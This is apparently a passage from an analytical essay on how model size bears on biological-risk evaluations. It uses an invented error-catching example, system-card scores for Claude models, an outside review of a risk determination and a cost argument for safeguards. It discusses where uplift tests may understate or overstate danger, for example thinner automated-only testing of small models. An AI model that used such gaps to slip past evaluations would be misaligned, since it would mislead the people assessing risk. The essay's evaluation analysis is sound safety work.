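| Large model, more convincing errors | 0.88 | 0.2 | 90.4% | 36% |
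| Large model, equally visible errors | 0.88 | 0.5 | 94.0% | 54% |

The large model's eight-point gain in accuracy would raise the success rate by 19 points if its errors were as easy to spot as the small model's. Because its errors are more convincing, almost all of that increase disappears. If users caught fewer than one in six of the large model's errors, they would do better with the small model.

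These numbers are invented, and they depend on several assumptions. The calculation treats errors as independent, but a model may get several related steps wrong at once. For the same error rate per step, clustered errors would leave more procedures with no mistakes. The calculation also assumes that any remaining error ruins the result, that beginners carry out correct steps perfectly, and that they fix every error they catch. Real users also overrule correct advice. If they spoiled 2% of the small model's correct steps, its success rate would fall from 35% to 29%.

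Accuracy can matter again when the beginner can test results. If the beginner can take a measurement after each step, and so catches and fixes 90% of errors however well the instructions read, the success rate is 82% with the small model and 89% with the large one. A single test at the end is less useful because it shows that something went wrong but not where, and repeating the same wrong instructions won't help.

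Most automated tests measure something like p, but d depends on both the user and the model. Some evidence from Opus 5.5 suggests that d is low for people outside their own field. In summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic gives no rate for this and no figures for smaller models in the family. Planted-error tests with non-experts could supply both.

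### How size affects safeguards

Anthropic has several times applied different safeguards to models in the same family. An early example appears in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) but released the larger Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 because it could not rule out dangerous uplift from that model.

Later in 2025, Anthropic released the next Sonnet model under the stricter ASL-3 (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*). That October, it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 (*System Card*, 2025). Because Haiku belongs to a smaller class of model, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, with no human uplift trials or expert red-teaming. It also skipped the government testing that some larger models had received.

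The main comparison in the Haiku card is with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already released under ASL-2. The two long-form tasks each combine writing a laboratory protocol with designing a biological sequence:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Task 1, protocol | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Task 1, sequence | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Task 1, overall | 0.76 | 0.60 |
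| Task 2, protocol | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Task 2, sequence | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Task 2, overall | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Haiku wrote protocols about as well as Sonnet 4 in both tasks, and slightly better than the larger Claude Opus 4.1 in the first (0.88 against 0.85). Haiku's sequence designs were much less consistent. Each overall score is close to the product of the protocol and sequence scores, so the poor sequence in the second task made the overall score low despite a good protocol. An evaluator who saw only the protocols would have missed this weakness.

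Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five sets of tests, and Anthropic judged that the results as a whole ruled out the need for ASL-3. The virology comparison adds little to that case because, with 279 questions, the four-point gap is about one standard error. Haiku also scored well above the experts' 22.1%, so beating the expert baseline did not by itself trigger stricter safeguards.

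Testing small models less thoroughly saves effort but may miss risk. In the ten-step example, users of the small model were nearly as likely to succeed as users of the large one because they caught more of its errors. Automated tests would have shown only that the small model was less accurate. We don't know whether beginners do catch small models' errors more easily, which is a reason to include at least one small model from the family in human trials.

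A year later, Anthropic treated all three models in the Claude 5.5 family as CB-1, but it applies a broader set of biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 than to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. The broader set also limits research that could be used for good or harm.

One overall ranking isn't enough to compare Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5. Sonnet scored close to Opus on three automated tests related to CB-1, but Anthropic estimates that it is well below Opus at developing anything new, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Size therefore seems to matter less for known methods than for original work, although the models' training may also differ. The CB-1 tests give little reason to think that a non-expert following a known procedure would get much less help from Sonnet than from Opus.

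Anthropic again used only automated tests on Haiku 5.5. The model did better than the larger Claude Opus 5 on one part of the RNA test but had difficulty turning its predictions into new designs.

In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger thezvi points out that Opus 5 seemed slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, yet got narrower biology safeguards than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. He asks why Fable 5 needed the stricter filters if Opus 5 did not. He suspects that larger models gain most on the hardest and most dangerous tasks, whereas virology questions look more like separate small steps. The Sonnet 5.5 results are consistent with this suspicion but do not confirm it. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 assesses its chemical and biological risk as no higher than that of Mythos 5.

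Developers can also use one product's test results to assess another. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with much more computing power, and OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it expects a difference to matter. Applying GPT-5.5's results to Pro is reasonable for stored facts but riskier for chemical calculations and structures, which benefit much more from extra reasoning.

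### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm occurs when a developer concludes from polished but wrong answers that a model gives dangerous uplift. Suppose a new model's plans are better organised than its predecessor's but contain the same fatal errors. Experts who rate overall quality might give the new plans higher marks, even though a beginner who followed them would fail just as often.

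The resulting restrictions can block legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad filters so that it could release the model sooner, and intended to make them more precise later. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Those false positives came from misclassifying individual requests, not from misjudging the model's abilities, but overestimating a model's abilities exposes more people to such filters.

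The opposite mistake is false reassurance, in which a developer or critic dismisses a real gain as better writing. Haiku 4.5 scored 32% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Mythos 5 scored 56%, a gap of nearly six standard errors. Better writing can't explain this gap, because the test gives no marks for it. The gain is in accuracy, though it reflects progress between generations as well as model size. Even a modest gain in accuracy can have a large effect over a long procedure, as in the ten-step example, where the success rate rose from 35% to 54%.

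Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's lower score on the virology task to the model's shorter answers. Longer answers could likewise explain a higher score. In either case, specialists need to check whether the added or missing text contains steps that the user needs.

### Critics of the evidence and the case for precaution

The tests that best separate correctness from polish are also the least like practical work, so the hardest decisions rely on experts' opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold. It mainly objects that the verdict depends too much on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

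The review also suggests that one automated test may have underestimated the model. In the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens and a two-hour limit on tool use. The review estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the resources, but its own prices, $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a human specialist, imply 6 to 15 times. More time or tokens might have raised the model's score, so Anthropic could report how performance changes with computing power.

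The review's third complaint is that no outside body appears to have checked the chemical and biological assessment before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators that tested the next model before release, including Frontier Design, which had taken part in the crop exercise. The review calls for a broader check than testing, in which outsiders would see the unpublished evidence and judge the company's conclusion.

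Anthropic concedes some of the same limits in the June card: it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, AI systems often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific results from a model takes expertise in both science and language models. These limits all suggest that test scores overstate uplift to beginners. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, the smaller model released in June, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

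The case for safeguards doesn't require proof of uplift. In an article from its Frontier Red Team, Anthropic argues that the combination of severe consequences and increasing plausibility makes biological risk an important priority. The argument can be put as a comparison of costs. If P is the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, F is the cost of restricting a harmless model and M is the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted, restrictions have the lower expected cost when

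P > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 times F, the developer should add safeguards once P exceeds 1%. This assumes the safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half, the threshold rises to about 2%.

For an outbreak that could kill many people, M may be thousands of times F, so a developer can reasonably restrict a model that probably gives no dangerous uplift. Anthropic's CB-1 decisions fit this reasoning. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds its chemical and biological judgement "with some uncertainty" and keeps the safeguards anyway. A CB-1 label therefore reflects a decision about acceptable risk and does not measure how much the model helps non-experts.
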